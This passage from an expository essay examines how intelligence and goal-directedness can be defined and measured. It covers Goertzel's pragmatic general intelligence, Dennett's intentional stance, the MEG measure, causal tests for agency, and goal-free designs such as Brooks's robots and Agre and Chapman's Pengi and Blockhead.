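$$\Pi_{\mathrm{eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

where $\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses $Q$ units of computation. On a single goal, a program that achieves 0.9 with 100 units gets 0.009, while one that achieves 0.6 with 20 units gets 0.03. This suits people who, like Wang, think that intelligence consists partly in using limited resources well. But a simple ratio can favour cheap failures. A program that achieves only 0.01 with a tenth of a unit gets 0.1 and beats both of the others. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*,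 suggests an alternative that avoids the division, which is to treat time, memory and energy as separate costs and balance them against achievement.

### Scoring a real agent

These formulas don't apply directly to a real rat, which encounters very few environments, lives for a few years and spends most of that time on things other than assigned tasks. Goertzel and colleagues' solution is to estimate a formal score from everyday life. They describe this as the opposite of an IQ test, which uses a formal score to predict how people will do in everyday life.

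The notation includes goals and rewards, so the paper describes a life without tests by keeping both constant. The agent receives the same goal symbol $g_0$ and the same reward $r_0$ at every step. A signal that never changes carries no information, so if the agent is pursuing a goal, that goal must be in its own mind.

They then bring in observers, which are agents that predict what other agents will do. An observer $\delta$ gets a rating for its ability to predict the agent $X$:

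$$\theta(\delta)\,\frac{\sum_{Y} \mathrm{sim}(X,Y)\,p(\delta,Y)}{\sum_{Y} \mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}$$

In this formula, $p(\delta,Y)$ is the observer's success at predicting agent $Y$, $\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)$ measures how closely $Y$ resembles $X$, and $\theta(\delta)$ is a prior probability for the observer. The sum includes $X$ itself. Because similar agents also count, an observer gains less from memorising what $X$ does. Suppose $X$ is a rat and the only other agent is its sister, with a similarity of 1/2. One observer predicts the rat with a success of 0.9 and the sister with 0.3, for a weighted average of $(0.9 + 0.15)/1.5 = 0.7$. A second observer scores 0.8 on both, so its average is 0.8. If their priors are equal, the second observer gets the higher rating, even though it predicts the rat less well.

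The examiner takes the highest-rated observer's model of $X$ and works out what that model would score on the tests. This counts as the score of $X$. If two observers tie, the examiner uses whichever comes first in an order fixed beforehand. Dennett also judges a description of an agent by its predictions, but the observers here don't have to describe $X$ in terms of beliefs and desires.

### Two models of one rat

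Suppose the tests involve only one goal, reaching the cheese, and two environments. In environment A (weight 0.7), the cheese is always in the same corner of the maze. In environment B (weight 0.3), the experimenter moves the cheese to a new corner before each run while the rat watches. The examiner has seen the rat only in A. One observer models the rat as having a mental map of the maze, and another models it as running a fixed series of turns. Both models predict the rat's behavior equally well in A, with a score of 0.8.

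In B, the map model scores 0.6, because it includes some lapses of attention, and the fixed-turn model scores 0. The totals are $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.74$ for the map model and $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.56$ for the fixed-turn model. If the two observers have the same rating, the order fixed beforehand decides between them, so reversing that order would change the rat's intelligence by 0.18 even though the rat itself would be the same.

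The models also disagree about whether the rat's intelligence is general or narrow. Goertzel measures an agent's breadth by how evenly its achievements, adjusted for computation, spread across contexts. He turns each context's weighted contribution into a share of the total and takes the entropy of the shares, which is 0 if one context supplies everything and rises as the shares even out. If computation costs the same throughout, the map model gets 76% of its total from A and 24% from B, for an entropy of 0.80 bits. The fixed-turn model gets everything from A, for 0 bits, so it is as narrow as an agent can be. (Breadth is separate from ability, and an agent that does equally badly everywhere is very broad.)

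The prior can determine which observer the examiner chooses even without a tie. An observer with a prior of 0.5 and an average success of 0.8 gets a rating of 0.40, while one with a prior of 0.3 that predicts perfectly gets 0.30, so the examiner chooses the model that predicts worse. An agent's score can then depend on the examiner's choice of prior, much as it depends on the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure.

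Watching the rat for longer in A won't help us choose between the models if they agree about everything it does there. The formalism doesn't specify what the rat would do in B either, so any claim about that comes from the observer. Goertzel and colleagues represent a real agent as doing nothing outside its own environment, but this is a convention, not a prediction about rats.

The uncertainty is limited because the rat's achievement in B must be between 0 and 1. Its total is therefore between 0.56 and 0.86, and an examiner could report this range instead of a single number. If A had a weight of 0.95, the range would be only 0.05 wide. But the measure averages over many different goals and environments, and most agents have encountered only a tiny part of them.

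Experiments can narrow the range of possible models. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a method that starts with every model expressible in a given vocabulary and eliminates models by querying the system, ideally until one remains. For example, a household robot might be asked what would happen if it followed a certain plan for moving things from the table to the dishwasher. The robot simulates the plan several times, and the answer is yes if any run reaches the goal. The equivalent test for the rat is to move the cheese to another corner. If the rat follows it there, the fixed-turn model is wrong. But this requires giving the rat the test, when the aim was to predict the result from its ordinary life.

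### What "if it were trying" means

The rat wants the cheese. It is harder to know what the hypothetical question means for a goal the rat doesn't have, such as when we ask how well it would do if it were trying to prove theorems.

Philosophers have long used questions of this form to define abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats the conditional analysis as the most prominent theory of this type. On this analysis, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The literature on abilities supports part of Goertzel's case. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby still has the general ability to serve, though she lacks the specific ability to serve there. Similarly, an agent can have abilities it never has occasion to use. The encyclopedia also reports Kittle's distinction between local abilities,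 which an agent can use only in a narrow range of circumstances, and global ones, which it can use in many. An agent scores higher on pragmatic general intelligence for global abilities than for local ones, as long as the circumstances have some weight.

The conditional analysis has trouble with agents that can't try. In an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man is so horrified by red sweets, which remind him of blood, that he can't bring himself to take one. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so if he tried, he would succeed. The analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one, but most people would say that he isn't.

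An agent that can't adopt a goal is in a similar position, and asking how well it would do could mean at least two things. We could leave the agent as it is, send it the goal symbol and the rewards, and see how it does. An agent that finds the cheese in any maze but ignores reward would keep finding the cheese, whatever goal the examiner set. Or we could imagine changing the agent so that it has the goal, but then the answer depends on the change. A rat with just enough extra brain to want to prove a theorem might still be hopeless at it. If we gave it enough to understand what a theorem is, it would be a very different animal, and we would learn little about ordinary rats from its score.

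The formulas leave the agent unchanged, although the words "if it were trying" suggest otherwise. The goal reaches the agent only as a symbol from the environment. Once the examiner has a model of the agent, the score therefore measures how well that model responds to goals that somebody else sets. But the real agent's goal symbol and reward were constant, so its history doesn't show how it responds when either changes. Two models can fit everything the agent has ever done and still make different predictions about whether it would respond to a new goal at all. This problem arises in familiar environments as much as in strange ones.

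*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) deals more bluntly with the gap between ideal and real agents. It uses ordinal numbers, which continue past infinity, to rate an ideal agent that consists only of what it knows. To rate real agents, we imagine commanding them to behave like the ideal one. Those that obey get a rating, but "there is little we can say" about the others. This avoids guessing, but it leaves out every agent that can't or won't take instructions, including rats. Goertzel and colleagues can score a rat, but only by letting the observer fill in the missing answers.

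Goertzel could reply that every estimate goes beyond the evidence, as when an engineer rates a bridge without seeing it collapse. But the engineer knows the strength of steel from tests on other pieces, and can calculate the effect of a heavier lorry. An observer would have similar grounds if it had seen other rats in environment B. The rating formula does reward success with similar agents, but only in the environment where the examiner has watched $X$. One repair would be to rate observers on similar agents in other environments too. Testing a few other rats in B would then probably break the tie between the map observer and the fixed-turn observer.

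He could also reply that the score is defined relative to the weights, the environment and the way of choosing an observer, and was never supposed to be a hidden property of the rat. Anyone who states these choices has then stated what the score means. This is enough for many purposes, but a claim that crows are more intelligent than rats should hold under any reasonable choice of observer. Otherwise, the result may depend more on that choice than on the crows.

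Goertzel and colleagues find the gap between their theory and practical AI awkward, and accept that it may be a shortcoming of the theory. They compare it to the large leaps scientists make from quantum theory to organic molecules. Chemists can check those leaps by measuring the molecule, but nobody can measure a rat's performance over all goals and environments. We can only check whether a model's predictions hold when the rat meets something new.

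### More than one thing to maximise

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats Goertzel's informal definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's as fundamentally in agreement. But in his 2021 review, Goertzel argues against understanding or engineering real general intelligences as simple maximisers of one utility function. He regards intelligence as open-ended, praises Weaver's thesis for taking this view, and thinks that no number or list of numbers can capture intelligence. Skill at achieving goals is one aspect that an examiner can measure. Others are joy, growth and choice, which he defines in terms of patterns. Joy is roughly the persistence of patterns over time, and growth is the creation of new ones.

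He suggests that early general AI systems should pursue versions of joy, growth and choice along with more concrete goals, such as survival and human safety. He doesn't think designers can settle these goals by formal definition alone, because any such system will have some leeway in interpreting them, and an advanced one will need to be able to revise its own goals.

One way to handle several goals without adding them up is to look for Pareto-optimal options, meaning that no other option does better on one goal without doing worse on another. In the rat's choice between a route with plenty of food, a safe route and a balanced one, all three are Pareto-optimal, even though the balanced route wouldn't score highest under any weighted average of food and safety. But Pareto-optimality doesn't determine which of the three the rat takes.

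Goertzel can reject a single utility function and still use his tests, just as a school can add up a pupil's marks in ten subjects without supposing that she is trying to maximise the total. Adding up the scores still needs a justification, however. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that Legg and Hutter, by weighting environments, assume that we can compare performance in different environments and combine it into one measure. Pragmatic general intelligence assumes this about goals as well as environments. It also covers only part of what Goertzel now means by intelligence. An artist whose work becomes richer every year may be creating many new patterns, and so growing in his sense, without getting any better at the goals that other people set her.

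## Goals as an observer's way of predicting behaviour

Goertzel's observers can predict a rat in any terms they like. In everyday life, people mostly predict each other, and many animals, by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that to have beliefs and desires is just to be successfully predictable in this way. On his view, the rat wants the cheese if that desire belongs to the interpretation that best predicts what the rat does.

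### Three stances

Dennett compares three strategies of prediction, or stances. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook uses this stance to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being filled with liquid helium.

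From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer attributes to it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to learn, and the desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones such as food, comfort and survival. The observer then predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. A hungry rat that has seen the cheese moved ought to want the cheese and believe it is in the new place, so the rat will probably go there. Such predictions are often rough. A chess player's next move is hard to guess, but an observer using the stance can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

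An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works for everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new prediction.

A thermostat is a slightly less trivial case. It has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and these are hardly about temperature, since the same device attached to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. The more they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do, and the more definite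 it becomes what its internal states are about. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real beliefs begin. He also reverses the usual order of investigation. He first checks that the intentional stance works, and then looks for internal states that play the part of representations, so he doesn't need to find an inner representation of the cheese before granting that the rat wants it.

There may still be a principled difference between thermostats and rats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those actions. What they have in common is the desire for food. A simple thermostat has one mechanism that covers everything it does, so we don't need to credit it with a desire to see what its actions have in common.

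### Whether the patterns are real

If goals are only an aid to prediction, a cleverer observer might not need them. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this point with Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating how the particles in people's bodies move. This might suggest that people have no goals from the Martians' point of view, and that our goals are therefore a fiction suited to our limited minds.

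Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares, but without the intentional stance they wouldn't see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman on the phone says it's fine to bring the boss to dinner within the hour, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every near miss at every junction. Dennett says nobody has to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

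In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes this more precise. A picture of five black bars, made up of 900 black or white dots, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, the sender can instead describe the bars in a sentence and list the nine exceptions at 10 bits each, which takes 90 bits plus the sentence. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The saving shrinks as more dots are wrong, and disappears if every dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

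He applies the test to a chess program built inside the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Someone who applied the rule to every cell would predict the grid perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew that the grid was playing chess could look for White's best move instead. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it, but they would do far less work.

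This is also Dennett's answer to the charge that goals are fictions. He compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points, not physical parts of an object. Physicists take them seriously because they capture how real forces act. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost is equally well defined but useless.

More than one pattern can compress the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what their friend Ella wants, and both do well over the years when they bet on her behaviour. Sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes. Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which account gives her real desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who also ties belief to interpretation, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales,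 which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. But Brown's and Jones's accounts sometimes predict different behaviour, so they differ in more than how they describe the same facts.

Sutton used Dennett's idea in a short 2016 essay on the definition of intelligence. According to Matuschak's notes, Sutton takes his goal-based definition of intelligence from the computer scientist John McCarthy and asks how we can know whether something has a goal. He answers that a system is goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. This makes goals depend more on the observer than they do for Dennett. By Sutton's test, a thermostat can stop being goal-seeking when a technician opens it, whereas Dennett resists the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Sutton's reward hypothesis is a separate account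 of goals, about how to write a goal down rather than when to credit a system with one. The two accounts are compatible, but a thermostat can pass the essay's test without ever receiving a reward.

### From a stance to a score

"Usefully" is vague, and researchers have tried to replace it with a number. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues compared the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which acts to increase some utility function, with the hypothesis that it is "just a device". Their method, as described in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability. It assumes that an agent takes its best action except in a fixed share of cases, when it acts at random, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities based on what the system does.

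Suppose an observer wants to know whether a rat choosing between left and right is an agent that goes for the cheese or a device that turns left. Both hypotheses allow for a random choice one time in five, so each gives the side it predicts a probability of 0.9. While the cheese is on the left, they make the same predictions, and the rat's choices don't favour either. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right and the rat goes right twice, the probability of those choices is 0.81 if it is an agent and 0.01 if it is a device. An observer who began with even odds should now be about 99% confident that the rat is an agent. But a device that turns towards the smell of cheese would fit these choices as well as the agent does, so in a small maze the conclusion may depend on the observer's priors. In a large maze with many dead ends, "it goes for the cheese" would be a much shorter description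 than a list of the correct turn at every place.

MacDermott and colleagues use pure chance as the comparison instead of a device. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts with a candidate utility function $U$, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfect maximiser would be a poor model of a mouse that makes mistakes, so they consider every level of average utility that a mouse could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible (this is the "maximum entropy" in the name). The model then assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

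$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbf{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbf{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $s$ is what the mouse observes and $d$ is what it does. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer mistakes, and when $\beta$ is negative it tends to pick the worse option. For a task with many steps, the formula uses the long-run value of each action, calculated backwards from the last step.

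The score of the mouse's actual policy $\pi$ is the predictive gain of the best-fitting member of this family over random choice:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best fit is $\beta = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, because the model then also gives the cheese a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the model's average log probability is $0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$. A model that assumes random choice gets $-1$, so the mouse scores 0.53 bits. A model that gave the cheese a probability of 0.99 would gain only 0.32 bits, because it would give the mouse's other moves a probability of just 0.01. One that gave the cheese a probability of 0.8 would gain 0.48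 bits.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese | Best-fitting $\beta$ | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |

In Dennett's terms, the score also measures how real the pattern in the behaviour is. Suppose we know where the cheese was in each of 1,000 trials and want to record what the 90% mouse did. Without the goal, the record takes 1,000 bits. With the goal and the right $\beta$, an efficient code uses about 470 bits, plus a few to state the goal and $\beta$, which is a saving of about 0.53 bits per trial.

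A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score as one that takes it 90% of the time. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes it can put a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than chance. The score rightly stays the same when the utilities are rescaled. It would change if $\beta$ were fixed at 1. Doubling the utilities would then raise the model's probability for the cheese from 88% to 98%, and a mouse that always takes the cheese would appear more goal-directed only because the researcher had used larger numbers. The score is zero for any outcome that the agent can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, since a longer task offers more evidence.

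A researcher who doesn't know the goal can search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both the known-goal and unknown-goal versions on a simulated grid where an agent has to walk from one top corner to the other past a cliff, while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. The best possible policy scored 37.8 for the task's own reward (in natural logarithms, over the whole walk) when there was one goal square, and 16.8 when there were three. More policies succeed when the target is larger, so success is weaker evidence of a goal.

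But when a neural network searched for the best utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36 however large the target was. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the reward for which its policy was optimal. In another test, a policy that followed the task's reward but took one random step in ten scored 2.4 for that reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can therefore differ from the one its designer intended.

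The measure is also poor at separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if a rat's turns affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, it will score at least as high for getting the cheese as for being full. The scores therefore don't show why the rat wants the cheese. The result is still useful to researchers who can't wait to observe long-term outcomes, because an agent that is goal-directed about next year must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow if it can affect next year only through tomorrow.

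### Whether the score is objective

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the mouse is pursuing something the researcher didn't record, it may look aimless. But any fixed policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is a case of the theorem that every behaviour fits some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about an agent's goals, and warn that a low score doesn't prove that the agent has none.

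*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its examples seem weak. In one, there is no cheese in the maze, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and they conclude that the definition counts every agent as directed towards whatever it can't affect. But every agent then scores 0 for the cheese, which is correct because its behaviour is no evidence either way.

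Other examples are harder. We could ask whether a mouse whose goal is to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to some. This sounds silly for a mouse, but similar questions arise for any agent that follows instructions in ordinary language. Or suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away. The second mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To predict what the first mouse will do, an observer has to model what it thinks the second is thinking, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure built for one agent in an indifferent environment will fail in such cases.

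They don't think looking inside the agent avoids the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about goals, since the networks only had to sort points into groups, and the classifier was given their raw weights, not what they did with their inputs. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be finding cheese, though nothing in its head distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

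Rajcic and Søgaard rightly conclude that a score reveals a relation between a system and the framework used to model it, but the score is still objective. Similarly, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are objective. A score of 0.53 bits measures how much better than chance a stated goal predicts a particular mouse's choices in a particular maze, and everyone who does the calculation will get the same answer. Stating the candidate goals also lets critics propose another goal and compare the scores. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools on roughly these terms, provided that researchers make their assumptions prominent and use the measures only in suitable settings. Dennett's problem of Brown and Jones remains, because two goals may score equally well, and the calculation then gives no basis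 for choosing between them.

### Goals as causes

Suppose a man at a party goes to the kitchen. He wants a snack, and he also wants to get away from a dull guest. Both desires predict that he will go, but perhaps only one of them causes him to. Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. On this view, a goal that predicts behaviour doesn't explain it unless the goal also helped produce it.

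As Dennett presents him, the philosopher Jerry Fodor makes the stronger claim that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, rather like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks some version of this may be true, but he denies that the success of the intentional stance depends on it. Similarly, the design of birds' wings follows the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in a bird states those principles.

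Dennett also holds that beliefs and desires can cause behaviour. A sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by should affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. He thinks causation requires only a difference of this kind, which experimenters can produce and test. The same test applies to the man at the party. If he would have stayed where he was with a more amusing guest beside him, then his wish to escape caused him to move.

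Kenton and colleagues turned this kind of "what if" into a formal test in *Discovering Agents* (2023). Drawing on Dennett's description of agents as systems "moved by reasons", they defined an agent as a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. As long as the cheese stays in one corner, a rat seeking it and a rat running a fixed series of turns both always reach it, so both receive the maximum MEG score. If the experimenter changes where the passages lead and lets both rats discover the change, only the cheese-seeking rat alters its turns, because only its behaviour depends on where the passages lead.

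This is an advantage over a score based on one unchanging environment, but MacDermott and colleagues also find faults in the test. A researcher has to label some variables in the causal model as mechanisms, and nothing determines which ones. The same mouse can count as an agent in one diagram but not in another that describes essentially the same situation. The test also gives a yes or no answer, while a measure of degree would suit Dennett's view better. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could compute MEG under such changes, which might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them in familiar conditions. Even if a rat passed the test, Fodor's question would remain open, because the test shows that the rat's behaviour depends on where its turns lead but doesn't identify the brain structure responsible.

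### Interpreting chatbots

Interpretationism covers views, like Dennett's, on which to have a belief or desire is to be best interpreted as having it. Goldstein and Lederman applied it to chatbots in 2025. The approach is attractive there because nobody can yet work out a chatbot's goals from the billions of numbers inside it, but an interpretationist can ask which beliefs and desires best predict what it writes.

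An observer could predict a chatbot's behaviour by assuming that it wants to help the user, or that it wants to produce the likeliest continuation of the text. These assumptions usually lead to the same predictions, since a helpful answer is often a likely one. They lead to different predictions when a user asks about a popular myth that most writers repeat, because a chatbot that wants to help would correct the myth, while one that wants to produce likely text would repeat it. The chatbot's initial training to predict text doesn't settle which assumption is right, since that depends on what the chatbot does now.

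The choice of outcome matters even more for a chatbot than for a mouse, because a chatbot does little besides write. MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text, since any fixed way of answering scores perfectly for the goal of giving exactly those answers. An observer has to name an outcome beyond the text, such as the user's program running, and test whether the chatbot's answers change when different answers are needed to achieve that outcome.

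## Intelligent behaviour without goals

Someone who predicts a chatbot's behaviour from its goals can't yet look inside it to check that it has them. In the 1980s, however, several researchers built machines simple enough that they knew what every part did. The machines stored no plans but still seemed to act with a purpose. Around the same time, an anthropologist filmed people using an office photocopier and concluded that people's plans also explain less of what they do than we think.

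This work is central to the case against describing intelligent activity in terms of goals and rewards, but the critics reject different claims. Some deny that an agent needs an internal goal, some deny only that plans control what it does, and others object mainly to measuring intelligence by goals.

### Robots built in layers

Early robots typically built a model of the room from sensor data, made a plan to reach a goal, and then followed the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan could fail. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, described robots that had no central model or plan.

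His first such robot, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest kept it from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The second layer made the robot wander by picking a random heading about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant open space and replaced the random heading with one that led there. All three layers ran at once, so the pushes from nearby obstacles still bent the robot's path while it explored.

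Brooks's robot Allen would set off for the far end of a room, swerve round a chair and carry on. No part of it had any record of a chair or compared any routes, though an observer might naturally suppose that it had planned its way round. Brooks held that the robot is a collection of competing behaviours, and that its central control exists only in the observer's interpretation.

A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans. One part found a can with a laser and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. That part sent the arm no message; the arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, and the arm drew back once they had closed. Each step left the world in a state that triggered the next, so Herbert didn't have to store the fact that it was fetching a can.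 If a person put a can between its fingers, Herbert took it as if it had found the can itself.

Herbert's builders wanted a robot that collected cans, and they arranged the triggers to produce one. Their goal explains the arrangement, but it doesn't mean the robot had a goal. Herbert is still a limited example of intelligence, because nobody could have switched it to collecting books without rebuilding parts of it, whereas a person can take on a new errand after hearing one sentence.

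Allen was also not entirely free of goals. Once its third layer had picked out a distant place, it tracked how far obstacles had pushed the robot off course and corrected for this, so some part of the robot represented its destination throughout the trip. But Allen had no stored aim of exploring that would explain why it made one trip after another. Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes a later clarification in which Brooks rejects explicit representations of goals within the machine but allows partial models of the world. A heading that a robot holds for half a minute seems to lie close to the border between an explicit goal and a partial model.

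An observer can still predict what Herbert will do by supposing that it wants cans, and Dennett would count that as a reason to say that it does. The prediction works when someone hands Herbert a can but fails when someone holds a pencil between its fingers, because the fingers close on anything that breaks the beam. Brooks's robots are good evidence that purposeful behaviour can arise without a stored goal, but they don't show that it is useless to talk about goals.

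Harder tasks caused more serious trouble. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) had listed eight levels of competence. Allen's three layers correspond to the first three. The fourth level builds a map and plans routes, and the fifth detects changes in the surroundings. The top three perform tasks by reasoning about the world, make plans to change it, and revise those plans based on how objects behave. So Brooks expected his robots to plan eventually, but the ones he and his students built stayed in the lower half of the list. Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record that it ever fetched a can from start to finish without a fault. Engineers also found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller.

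### A program that plays without a plan

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) described a program that came closer to skilled human activity. The program plays Pengo, a fast video game in which a penguin fights off bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A cube slides in a straight line, so it only hits a bee that is in line with it.

Suppose no cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin could line one up by kicking it to the right so that it stops against a second cube. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) compares how two programs would deal with this. A planner would list four steps: go to the left of the first cube, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it at the bee. It would then work through the list, constantly checking that no bee had wandered off or disturbed the cubes.

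Pengi chooses its next move from what it sees now, without following a list. If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in between, Pengi kicks the cube. If such a cube is nearby but not next to the penguin, Pengi moves towards it. If no cube is in line, but Pengi could kick one so that it stops against another in the right place, Pengi goes to the cube it would have to kick. Pengi may well make the same four moves as the planner. But the planner makes the last kick because it has reached step four, while Pengi makes it because the kick will probably kill the bee, and would do the same if the cube had got there by accident.

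Pengi also has no names for individual bees. It keeps track of "the bee I am chasing", which may be one bee now and another a few seconds later. This looks very much like a goal, and Agre and Chapman describe Pengi's activity as directed at killing certain bees, staying clear of others and winning the game. But they deny that an agent acts as it does because it has a certain plan.

The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected that a system without planning needs a response ready for every situation, and that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Forty yes-or-no sensors allow $2^{40}$ combinations, or about a trillion. As a hard case, he proposed stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) replied with Blockhead, a program that Chapman wrote in a day. It handles 45 blocks, which have $45!$ or about $10^{56}$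 possible arrangements, using a control circuit of only 152 logic gates.

Blockhead copies a stack that someone has built as a model. It keeps a few markers on the scene, much as a reader keeps a finger on a line of text. One marker is on the block to copy next, starting at the bottom. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of it to the table, and adds it to the new stack. Then it moves the first marker up by one block, and if the marker is now over empty space, the copy is finished. Blockhead can ignore nearly all of the $10^{56}$ differences because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way, only that something is. (Its vision was partly a cheat, since it could read the simulation's data directly.)

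This answers Ginsberg's counting argument, but it isn't a case of behaviour without a goal. If someone changes the model, Blockhead builds a different stack, so the model serves as a goal that is on the table instead of in memory. People also rely on their surroundings this way. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) studies how activity becomes simpler when agents maintain conventions in their environment. For example, a cook who always puts the clean knives back in the same drawer doesn't have to keep track of them. A researcher who looked for goals only inside the agent could therefore miss some.

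Blockhead succeeds because everything it needs is in view. Its approach would help much less with packing a passport, since nothing in the bedroom shows what will happen at the border. Chapman grants that many tasks require people to make and use plans. He calls reactive systems "inherently myopic", although he denies that Pengi is one, and he lists Pengi's own faults: it can play only one game, doesn't improve with practice, and can't recognise some kinds of new situation. In a 1986 paper reprinted on Chapman's website, Meaningness, he and Agre suggest that abstract reasoning emerges from concrete activity. They ask how this could happen even in principle, and neither Pengi nor Blockhead shows how.

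### Plans as something to consult

Even if people use plans, they may not use them as many AI researchers had assumed, as a kind of computer program that a person or robot executes step by step. Agre and Chapman give several reasons to doubt this view. Working out a complete plan can take an impossible amount of computation, other agents keep changing the world, and no plan can include every detail. Whoever follows the plan also has to work out what its words refer to.

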